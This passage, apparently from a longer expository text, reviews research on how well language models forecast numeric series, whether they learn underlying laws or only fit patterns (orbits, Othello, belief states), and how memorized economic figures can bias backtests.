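Gruver and colleagues tested their method, LLMTime, with GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 70B on 29 datasets from three benchmark collections. Although the rival methods had trained on the series they were forecasting, LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest mean absolute error (the average distance between forecast and outcome) on each collection as a whole. But its results varied a lot within a collection. In the one that included traffic, weather and exchange rates, it was the best method on some datasets and the worst on others.

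GPT-4 had considerably larger forecasting errors than GPT-3. It was less well calibrated, and the researchers could not easily make its tokenizer split numbers into single digits. LLaMA-2's chat versions also tended to forecast worse than the versions without chat training. Among models without such training, forecasts improved with scores on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects. The forecasting skill therefore seems to come from pretraining, and later training can damage it.

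The benchmark series were public, so GPT-3 might have memorized some of them. The team thought this unlikely, because the series appear rarely online and LLMTime's formatting is unusual. They also tested GPT-3 on three series from after September 2021, when its training text ended: hourly traffic in Istanbul, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC, and daily electricity figures for Turkey. It predicted the last 30 values of each about as well as the standard methods, or better. GPT-3 could not have memorized these exact values, but the test covers only 90 of them. The TSMC series is especially weak evidence, because yesterday's share price is already hard to beat as a forecast.

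### A bias toward simple and repeating patterns

Infinitely many rules fit any finite list of numbers. The rule n² fits 1, 4, 9, 16 and gives 25 next, but n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also fits and gives 49. Gruver and colleagues attribute LLMTime's success to language models' bias toward continuations that follow simple rules.

In one test, a search program fitted formulas of increasing complexity to the first 70% of a series of noisy values of x + cos x. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to continuations from formulas that balanced accuracy against complexity. Very short formulas missed the pattern, and very long ones also fitted the noise.

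Language models also tend to repeat themselves, which is a nuisance in prose but helps them predict seasonal series. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, a model can predict 1.0 by copying, without any arithmetic. To continue a trend such as 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4, it has to add 1.4 each time. Series that combined repetition with a trend were harder. GPT-3 continued them correctly only sometimes, while GPT-4 did so more consistently.

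A model can continue a pattern without being able to identify it. Given the code for several functions and asked which one had produced a series, GPT-4 beat chance if it reasoned step by step. But it was better at continuing the same kinds of series than at identifying the functions that produced them.

LLMTime removes the title, dates and units from a column. If airline passenger counts and a river's flow happened to rescale to the same digits, the two prompts would be identical and so would the model's probabilities. Unless the model recognizes the series, its forecast can't use information about air travel from its training text. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence that GPT-3 had a general skill at extrapolating patterns, but weak evidence that it had a process model of air travel or of anything else in the benchmarks. GPT-3 must have learned this skill from text, because LLMTime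 involves no further training. Little of it may have come from records, however, since copying and counting also help predict source code and numbered lists.

### Small noise, large errors

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* that this skill is fragile. GPT-4 continued clean mathematical curves, such as a line multiplied by a sine wave, almost perfectly, but its errors grew sharply when the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to inputs between 0 and 1. For a predictor that knew the curve, this noise would have raised the mean absolute error from zero to only √(2/π) × 0.001, or about 0.0008.

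The team also compared several models on eight real series, before and after adding noise. Their linear model predicts future values as weighted sums of past ones. They fitted it only to the sequence that each language model received as its prompt, so it had no more data to learn from. The mean absolute errors were:

| Model | Original series | Gaussian noise added | Some values missing |
|---|---|---|---|
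| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.72 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Linear model | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On the original series, the best language models did about as well as the linear model. Noise made most of them worse and left the linear model almost unchanged. On noisier data, the linear model was ahead from the start, with an error of 0.23 on exchange rates compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o. The results for missing values may partly reflect the researchers' choice to fill the gaps with a constant. Gruver and colleagues instead wrote "NaN" (not a number) in the gaps, and LLaMA-2 70B performed fairly well.

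Longer inputs did not reliably reduce error. When Park's team doubled the input from 384 to 768 readings from electricity transformers, GPT-4o's error with the LLMTime format rose from 0.23 to 0.33.

They suspect that writing numbers as tokens exaggerates small differences. For example, 0.700 and 0.699 are nearly equal but share no digit after the decimal point. Tokenization may not be the whole explanation, though. *Univariate to Multivariate* (Madarasingha, Sohrabi and Tari, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini continued a repeating list of words but lost the pattern when the list also contained irrelevant words. This single example is weak evidence that the models have trouble separating a pattern from clutter of any kind.

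Madarasingha's team improved forecasts by splitting each series into slow trends and fast fluctuations, and having a language model continue each part separately. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the mean squared error by 26.8% relative to the methods they compared it with. But they also trained a small neural network to correct the slow part, so not all of the improvement came from the language model.

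Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, report that adding noise to a series can improve a model's forecasts. They make several slightly different noisy copies of the series, have the model continue each one, and take the median. Forecasts improved even on two new datasets that were not in the training text of any model they used. Their theoretical argument assumes a model at an exact optimum of its training objective, which no real model reaches.

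The two findings can both be right. Park's team gave the models a series with one fixed set of errors, while Yin's team took a median over many sets, so the effects of particular digits would tend to cancel. In either case, forecasts depend on details that have nothing to do with the process behind the series. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* that deliberately chosen changes to the input did much more damage than random noise. A predictor that modeled the causes of the evening rise in electricity use should be less sensitive to such changes.

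### Series from simulated systems

Language models can cope with some kinds of randomness. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024) reports tests on simulated series, for which researchers know the rule that generates each value. One example is the logistic map:

next value = 3.9 × x × (1 − x)

Starting from 0.5, the rule gives 0.975, then 0.095, then 0.335. Although the rule is short, the sequence is chaotic, so copying an earlier stretch soon gives wrong predictions. The researchers also used a version with random noise at each step, and Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one.

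With enough values in the prompt, the models accurately estimated the probabilities of moving from one value to the next. Their loss fell as a power of the amount of context, which the researchers call an in-context scaling law. For example, if the loss fell as N^(−0.5), where N is the number of values in the prompt, four times as many values would halve it. This improvement suggests that the models were estimating each rule from the prompt, not just recalling it from training.

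A predictor could estimate a rule this way without finding its equation. It could look for the earlier value closest to the current one and copy the value that followed it. The slope of the logistic map is never steeper than 3.9, so without noise, a match within 0.01 would give a prediction within 0.039. A longer prompt would contain closer matches, so this method would also improve with context. These loss curves alone can't show whether accurate prediction ever reveals the underlying law.

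These results are compatible with Park's. A transition rule covers a single step, while some of Park's forecasts ran 192 steps ahead, with each predicted value added to the input for the next.

### What text pretraining contributes

Other researchers build language models into larger forecasting systems. Some trained layers convert a series into the model's internal format, and others convert the model's output into a forecast. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Tan, Merrill and colleagues tested three such systems by removing the language model or replacing it with a single small layer. They compared each full system with three simplified versions on 13 datasets, using two measures of error, for 26 comparisons per system.

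In all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll, at least one of the three simplified versions beat the full system. These counts favor the simplified versions, because if all four versions were equally good, one of the three would come first in 19 or 20 comparisons by luck. The OneFitsAll result therefore suggests that its language model made no difference, while Time-LLM's seems to have made the forecasts worse. Time-LLM also took 3,003 minutes to train on a weather dataset, compared with about 2 minutes for the simplified versions.

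After training on the time series, CALF also performed at least as well with random starting weights as with weights from text pretraining. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis*, found that simple models such as linear regression can often match language models on time-series tasks.

Neither result disproves LLMTime's ability to forecast. In LLMTime, the language model does all the forecasting, with only a prompt to learn from. In the systems Tan's team tested, the other layers could learn the patterns directly from thousands of readings, which left little for text pretraining to add.

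Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that earlier studies were too small to reveal the benefit. They trained a system built around GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on 55 datasets at once, then tested it on later data from 10 familiar datasets and on 7 new ones. When GPT-2's weights could change during this training, starting from text-pretrained weights gave better forecasts than starting from random ones on 7 of the 10 familiar datasets and 5 of the 7 new ones.

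In another version, GPT-2's weights stayed fixed. The pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 datasets, but so did removing GPT-2 altogether. Fixed random weights scramble the input, which makes them a weak baseline. The pretrained version beat both alternatives on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 new ones, so text pretraining seems to help most when a series differs from those in the system's training data. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* similarly reports a lasting advantage for text-pretrained models when little time-series data is available.

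### Models trained on series instead of text

Researchers can also train large models directly on thousands of numerical series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, calls these time-series foundation models and explains that they can forecast a new series without estimating a new model for it. Some treat a short run of consecutive values as one token, while others sort values into numbered bins. These models avoid the problem of splitting numbers into digits, and they learn from nearly pure records. But they usually learn only the shape of each series, without text that explains what the numbers measure.

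In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the system with fixed GPT-2 weights had lower errors than two of these models, Chronos on all seven new datasets and Moirai on five. However, the GPT-2 system had also trained on a large collection of series, so the tests did not compare training on text alone with training on numbers. Chronos and Moirai have both had newer versions since.

How the frontier language models of 2026 compare is an open question. A fair test would use series recorded after every tested model's training cutoff, and the review calls such testing central. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses newly collected data for this reason, but it tests time series models such as Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0 and no language models. Park's results, which cover models up to GPT-4o, may be a poor guide to much newer ones.

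Some recent systems don't rely on a language model for the numbers. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that adjust a baseline forecast, as a human analyst might after reading the news.

### Forecasting with text beside the numbers

A model predicting a column of daily sales can learn from a sentence next to it that the shop will close on Thursday for repairs, which it couldn't learn from the sales figures. Suppose the shop closes on a random 2% of days. Without any notice, the log loss from predicting whether it will be open is 5.6 bits on a closed day and 0.03 bits on an open one, for an average of 0.14 bits per day. A reliable notice removes this loss. The average reduction is small because closures are rare, but when the shop does close, even an excellent extrapolation of the column would be badly wrong.

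The benchmark *Context is Key*, by Williams and colleagues, tests forecasts that need this kind of text. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) says its comparisons show that using language along with past observations makes predictions more accurate under rare events. Park and colleagues add that models given relevant domain knowledge significantly outperformed purely numerical ones. Language models can also be useful here without producing the numbers themselves. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) uses them to bring written context into a time-series model's forecasts, and compares this with prompting four open language models directly.

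These tests come closer to measuring knowledge of a process than tests with unlabeled columns do, because the model needs to know how a closure affects sales. But it may not have learned this from records, since people also explain in ordinary prose that a closed shop sells nothing.

A simple way to look for such knowledge would be to change only the heading. Suppose six monthly figures rise steadily from 40 in January to 66 in June. They should fall by October under the heading "Ice cream sales, England", but might keep rising under "Subscribers to a new magazine". The column covers less than a full year, so a model couldn't tell from the numbers alone which forecast to make.

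## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

GPT-3 could continue a column of numbers after researchers had removed the heading and units, so a model can extrapolate without knowing what the numbers measure. Planetary orbits are a cleaner test of how far prediction can go without such knowledge, because we know the law behind every number. Johannes Kepler could predict planets accurately because he knew that each follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to tides and falling objects. A network that learns to predict orbits might rely only on their shape, as Kepler did, or on the force that produces them, as Newton did.

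### What counts as a process model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a definition that researchers can test. What they call a world model is a process model with two parts:

- a state space Φ, the set of states the process can be in
- a map φ that assigns each history of observations x to a state φ(x)

A task fits this process model if its answer depends on the history only through the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. A predictor has learned the process model if it tends to pick functions of this form when it learns new tasks from a few examples.

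The state of a planet and its sun consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. This state determines the planet's next position, its energy and the force on it. If two records end in the same state, a predictor with the process model will give the same answer to any question about that state, even if one record is twice as long.

A curve fit can be as accurate as the underlying law at the original task. For example, the rule that a planet returns to the same place after each period predicts its positions well, but it doesn't help calculate the force on the planet.

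### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

To test this, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. Half the sequences gave positions a week apart, and the other half six months apart. The team turned each coordinate into a token by dividing the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind current language models, on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

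On new solar systems, the model's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position, and 100 steps ahead it was roughly 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on a new task, to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

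F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The first test used the planets of our solar system and gave the model the true force at 1% of the points. The model predicted the force poorly at the other points.

Next they fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in a larger set of 10,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the model's predictions for five random samples. It found a different formula each time, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) for one sample and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another. When they instead gave a simple nearest-neighbor method the true state, symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

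The model probably had not stored these formulas as laws. The search program always returns a formula, so if the predictions follow no simple rule, it may return a different one for each sample.

The task was solvable because the fine-tuning data included the true force at two points in every test system. The masses don't change within a system, so a predictor using the inverse-square law could have calculated the force everywhere else. Positions alone would not have been enough. A planet's mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its path around a fixed sun doesn't reveal how heavy it is. The team also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and again its predictions did not follow Newton's law.

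### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one function of the state, so Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to test for a more general tendency. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when many rules fit the examples.

The probe is easiest to follow in their simplest setting, where an agent moves along a row of five positions. Each token is a step right, a step left or a pause. The agent starts at position 1, so "right, right, left" and "right, pause" both end at position 2. The probe has six steps:

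1. Choose the states to test for, here the five positions.
2. Invent a task by randomly giving each state the label 0 or 1.
3. Draw 100 histories and label each one according to its final state.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on these examples.
5. Have the copy label a fixed set of new histories.
6. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks and compare the labels of pairs of histories.

The examples may leave some states unlabeled, so the probe doesn't score the copies on accuracy. It measures two kinds of agreement instead:

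respecting states = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same label | different states)

The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect. Both are necessary because a model that gave every history the same label would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any of them.

In the five-position setting, the transformer always ranked a legal move first, but scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running summary after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

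A planet's state varies continuously, so the invented tasks for orbits were linear functions of the state. The team compared the orbit model with an oracle that received the state directly. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The record of a game lists only the squares played, so a predictor has to infer the board position from those moves.

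Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games, and 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. Yet it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84.

Many of the boards that the models confused with each other allow the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing such pairs and 0.63 at distinguishing pairs with different legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. The models seem to have learned mainly the parts of the board that matter for predicting the next move.

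Pretraining still gave the transformer useful information about the board. After fine-tuning to identify which color had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network without pretraining. The Othello probe was also fairly narrow, since it used only 210 openings of ten moves each.

### The force test on general language models

The orbit model had trained only on coordinates, while general language models have also trained on text about gravity. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested three such models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were. Most of the predictions were poor.

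A solver who recognized the inverse-square law would have needed only one of the ten forces. In the paper's example prompt, the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), with the sun at (0, 0). The squared distances from the sun are 728.3 there and 656.5 at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), so the last outcome should be

2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5 = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so the difficulty was probably in recognizing that it applied. But the test was small and used one style of prompt, and newer models may do better.

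### How context length changes what a model learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa's team trained it. Liu's team changed the coordinates, the training noise and the context length.

When coordinates are tokens, the network starts with no information about which bins are close together. Vafa's published model had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues estimated each bin's position from the numbers that represent it inside the model, the R² was 0.86. A model with such an imprecise map of bin positions can't calculate distances accurately, let alone an inverse-square force. More bins make the map harder to learn. In Liu and colleagues' tests on simple waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

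They therefore gave the network continuous coordinates and trained it to minimize squared error, which is equivalent to log loss for a bell curve of fixed width. But small errors now built up when the model fed its predictions back in to forecast further ahead, and the predicted planet sometimes fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the forecasts much more stable. The continuous model then predicted better than the token model at every amount of training data they tried.

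These two changes improved the forecasts, but the model still didn't represent force precisely until the researchers shortened its context to two positions. They tested this with linear probes, which try to calculate a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal values:

| Positions in context | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
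| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

Two positions are enough because Newton's law links each position to the two before it. If the time step Δt is short, then approximately

next = 2 × current − previous − Δt² × GM × current / r³

where M is the sun's mass and the positions are measured from the sun. Take a circular orbit with a radius of 1, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the values of GM and Δt in the simulation. If the planet moves from (1, 0) to (0.9801, 0.1987), the formula predicts (0.9209, 0.3894) next. The true position is (0.9211, 0.3894). Continuing in a straight line would give (0.9601, 0.3973), so the force term removes almost all of the error.

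The model with the longer context fits ellipses and forecasts better than the one that computes forces. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. If each position has a random error of size s, doubling the current position and subtracting the previous one to predict the next one gives an error of about √5 × s, or 2.2 × s. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out much of this noise.

The ellipse-fitting model also represents more of the state than a simple curve fit would. For a sun of known mass, an ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's speed, so they contain nearly the same information as its position and velocity. But the model does not precisely represent the force that produces the ellipse. A predictor can therefore track the state of a process well without learning the law that governs it.

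The reply shows that a transformer can learn to represent force, but the setup made this easier. GM was 1 for every orbit, so the acceleration depended only on the current position. In Vafa's simulation, the sun's mass varied, and a predictor would need at least three positions to infer it. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not check whether their two-step model learned new tasks as functions of the state. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) sets up a test in which the same models forecast 128 frames of an orbit from 32 and learn forces from 25 examples per orbit.

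### When the mechanism is the cheapest route

Vafa's simulation ignored the pull between planets and used Kepler's equation to calculate each planet's position on its ellipse. A predictor that fitted these ellipses perfectly would have the lowest possible loss, so knowing Newton's law could not have lowered it. The law would have helped if the planets had noticeably disturbed each other's orbits.

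Log loss rewards accuracy however a model achieves it. Training should therefore lead a model to learn the mechanism behind a record only when that is the easiest way to predict the record, given the model's design and training data. In the thermometer log, for instance, a simple rule based on yesterday's reading saved 1 of the 2.3 bits that a good forecast would save.

With a shorter history, a model has less data for fitting curves, so it might be more likely to learn the mechanism. Many news stories mention only one or two past measurements, so this may apply to them more than to long tables. That is an extrapolation from the orbit experiments, and nobody has shown it for news text.

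### Boards and belief states inside sequence models

Other experiments have found that sequence models do represent the hidden state of a process. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on random legal games. Only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. When the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves from the training data, the error rate was only 0.02%, so the network was not just repeating games it had memorized.

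Small neural networks used as probes could read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal values with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. The researchers then changed those values so that the probe would report a different color for one disc. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a legal game. The network was evidently using its representation of the board to predict moves.

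Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a simple linear probe works too, with 99.6% accuracy in the best layer, if it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Late in the game, though, the network often computed the legal moves before the full board. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough, so the same network may use both the board and shortcuts that don't need it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found board representations in seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

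These findings are compatible with Vafa's because a network can use a detailed representation of the board to predict moves but still rely on something else when it learns a new task.

The best possible predictor of a process with hidden randomness tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far. Suppose a source repeats 0, 1 and a random binary digit, and the predictor starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After "0, 1", the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 each have a probability of 50%. After "1, 0", the probabilities are also 50%, but only because the position in the cycle is still uncertain. The two histories give the same odds for the next digit but different odds for the one after it.

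Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sources of this kind. One source produced two random digits, then a third that indicated whether they differed. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next digit, but the transformer represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and differences in next-digit odds much less closely (R² = 0.31).

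The loss can reward keeping these distinctions because they may affect later predictions, which seems to conflict with the merging of Othello boards. But a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to carry every distinction forward. Shai and colleagues point out that the relevant theorem covers recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, and that its implications for transformers are less obvious. The ability to look back can't be the whole explanation, since Vafa's recurrent networks also merged boards.

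Shai's sources had only three to five hidden states, and tracking them was the natural way to predict well. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained for the task. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes could read the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and source. When they replaced a belief state inside a model, its predictions changed to match the new one.

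The models' outputs were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B's outputs were typically about as accurate as a rule based on the last three to five letters, although its internal values contained enough information to do better. The researchers had also chosen sources that the models predicted well, so the results don't show how often models track hidden states in general.

### From toy data to large language models

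Ordinary text is a harder test because nobody knows its true hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addressed this by adding a known hidden variable. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while the variable biased its word choices in one of eight directions. The variable usually stayed the same from one token to the next and occasionally moved to a neighboring direction on a ring. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from this text, with no labels for the variable.

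The new model tracked the variable only partly. A probe could read the belief state with an R² of 0.49 and identify the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. Much of this tracking didn't depend on having learned how the variable moved. A control model, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any direction, had an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The variable provided only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, which Jerpelea thinks is why it had a limited effect on the model's internal structure. Many processes behind real records may have a similarly small effect on the words around them.

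*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether models represent the hidden variables of natural language in this way. Its search of a large pretrained model found one candidate for such a representation that was supported by both prediction and intervention.

Toy experiments can show that accurate prediction doesn't require the underlying law, and that training on sequences can produce a representation of hidden states, but not how often either happens in a large model trained on varied text. Vafa's orbit model had only one kind of record to predict. A large text collection may also include the periods of moons, the paths of spacecraft and the times of tides. Predicting all of these with a single account of gravity might take fewer resources than using a separate shortcut for each. But the collection also contains physics textbooks, so a model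 that uses Newton's law correctly may have learned it from them instead of from measurements.

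## Remembering an outcome or modeling what produced it

A football score that a model predicts correctly may appear elsewhere in its training text, just as Newton's law appears in textbooks. If so, the model could have predicted the score without modeling the process that produced it or fitting a curve. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned about the world from records, unless we know how it got the answer.

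### Three routes to a score

Suppose a language model gives "2–1" a high probability in a report of the Rovers match. It may be recalling the score because another training document stated it. It may be inferring the score from other texts about the same match or its consequences. Or it may be forecasting the score using only information that doesn't depend on the result, such as how many goals each team usually scores. Only forecasting requires a model of what led to the outcome.

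A predictor can infer a score from sibling documents with very little knowledge of football. Suppose one league table lists Rovers with 30 goals scored and 22 conceded, and the table printed after the match lists 32 and 23. Subtraction gives a score of 2–1. A column that mentions Rovers' narrow win is less informative. Like the phrase "edged past", it leaves 1.3 of the score's 3.4 bits of uncertainty, and a predictor has to know how common each scoreline is to make full use of it.

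Remembering an outcome and modeling what produced it can overlap. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a language model's internal values gave better estimates of economic and financial variables than its written answers did. The paper suggests that a model may know enough about US counties to estimate a figure for one of them without having seen that exact figure. Some of that knowledge may come from texts written after the figure was published, so a good estimate is not necessarily a forecast.

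### When remembering pays

Suppose the 2–1 score appears in 1,000 documents, and a model that doesn't remember it has a loss of 3.4 bits each time. Remembering it saves up to 3,400 bits over training. A process model that saves 0.1 bits on each of a million different scores saves 100,000 bits, about as much as remembering 29 scores that each appear in 1,000 documents.

The process model reduces total loss more, but storage matters too. Storing the score takes about 3.4 bits, plus whatever links it to the right match, so each stored bit saves up to 1,000 bits of loss. If the process model took 36,000 bits to store, each stored bit would save about 2.8 bits. A score that appears in only two documents saves at most 1 bit per stored bit, less than the process model would. A model with limited capacity would therefore reach the lowest loss by storing the famous scores and modeling the rest.

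Remembering a match's score can't help a model predict it the first time it appears in training, because the training program calculates the loss on the prediction before it adjusts the model. If only one document reports the score and the program goes through the text once, remembering it never lowers the loss. If the program repeats the text, remembering the score lowers the loss from the second pass onward, but it still doesn't help the model predict the scores of new matches.

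The training program has no information about which scores will come up again, so it adjusts the model slightly toward every score in the text. When a score is repeated, these adjustments add up until the model reliably remembers it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the amount of training text a model reproduces grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Larger models also reproduced more, as did models given a longer stretch of the original text as a prompt.

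### Documents in shuffled order

Developers usually shuffle training documents, so a model may see a match report after the following month's league table. Suppose the report and nine later documents all reveal the score. The model would always see the report first if the documents were in date order, and would have to forecast the result, but in random order the report comes first only one time in ten.

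Even when no earlier document revealed the result, the model has usually trained on text about later events. Suppose a share price moves randomly from day to day. A predictor that remembers Monday's and Wednesday's prices can guess their average for Tuesday, which lowers its loss by half a bit compared with using Monday's price alone, even in an efficient market. Training in random order thus rewards filling gaps in a known history, which is easier than predicting what comes after it.

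### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memory by compression. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. If the trained model gives a text the probability q and the reference model gives it r, then

memorized bits = log₂ [max(q, r) / r]

If the reference model gives 2–1 a probability of 9.2% and the trained model gives it 90%, the trained model has memorized 3.3 bits. If both give it 9.2%, the trained model has memorized nothing about this match, however much it has learned about football.

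To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings. Storage leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test with random labels, in which its small transformers stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so capacity depends heavily on the setup. Morris and colleagues trained their models until storage stopped rising, and a model that goes through its text once would presumably store less.

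At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, enough for more than 8 billion football scores. But Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than 0.002 bits per token. Such a model has ample room for every famous result but can't memorize most of its training text.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with real text. As the dataset grew, models memorized more of it until they reached capacity. With still more text, memorization fell and the models learned more general patterns. The reference model was larger and its training text included the same documents, so anything both models had memorized would have counted as general knowledge.

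### Economic figures that GPT-4o remembers

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for economic figures by name and date. Its training text ended in October 2023, so they could compare dates from 1990 up to that cutoff with dates after it:

| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
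| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| The same, given the two previous closes | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Direction of the daily move, given the two previous closes | 80.8% correct | 54.4% correct |

The later results cover only 6 quarters of GDP, 17 months of unemployment and about 300 trading days, but the difference for the index is far too large to be chance.

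When the prompt included the two previous closes, memory barely showed in the average error, because repeating yesterday's close is already accurate, but it did show in predictions of the move's direction. A predictor that gave each of those predictions an 80.8% probability would save 0.29 bits a day, about 1,000 times the saving from being right 51% of the time. A study that reported only the average error could have missed this.

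GPT-4o remembered share prices better for companies that people write about more. In the ten years before the cutoff, its average error on month-end prices was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. This fits the effect of duplication that Carlini's team found.

Some of the apparent gaps in recall may be due to share splits. Over the whole period, GPT-4o's average error was 0.4% for Meta but 36% for Apple, and its Apple prices were 35% too low on average. The researchers suggest that older data are less well represented in the training text. But the model may also have recalled prices adjusted for later splits, which would be far below the prices at the time. Meta was the only one of the seven large technology companies tested that had never split its shares.

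GPT-4o could also identify a date from that day's news. Given about nine front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal*, it named the exact day 47% of the time for days before the cutoff and 8% of the time for days after it. Removing the date from a prompt but leaving the news in may therefore not hide the date from the model.

### Instructions to ignore the future

Economists often backtest a forecasting method, meaning they test it on past data. A backtest has look-ahead bias when the method uses information from after the forecast date. Recalling the outcome causes this bias, and inferring the outcome from sibling documents can too. The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

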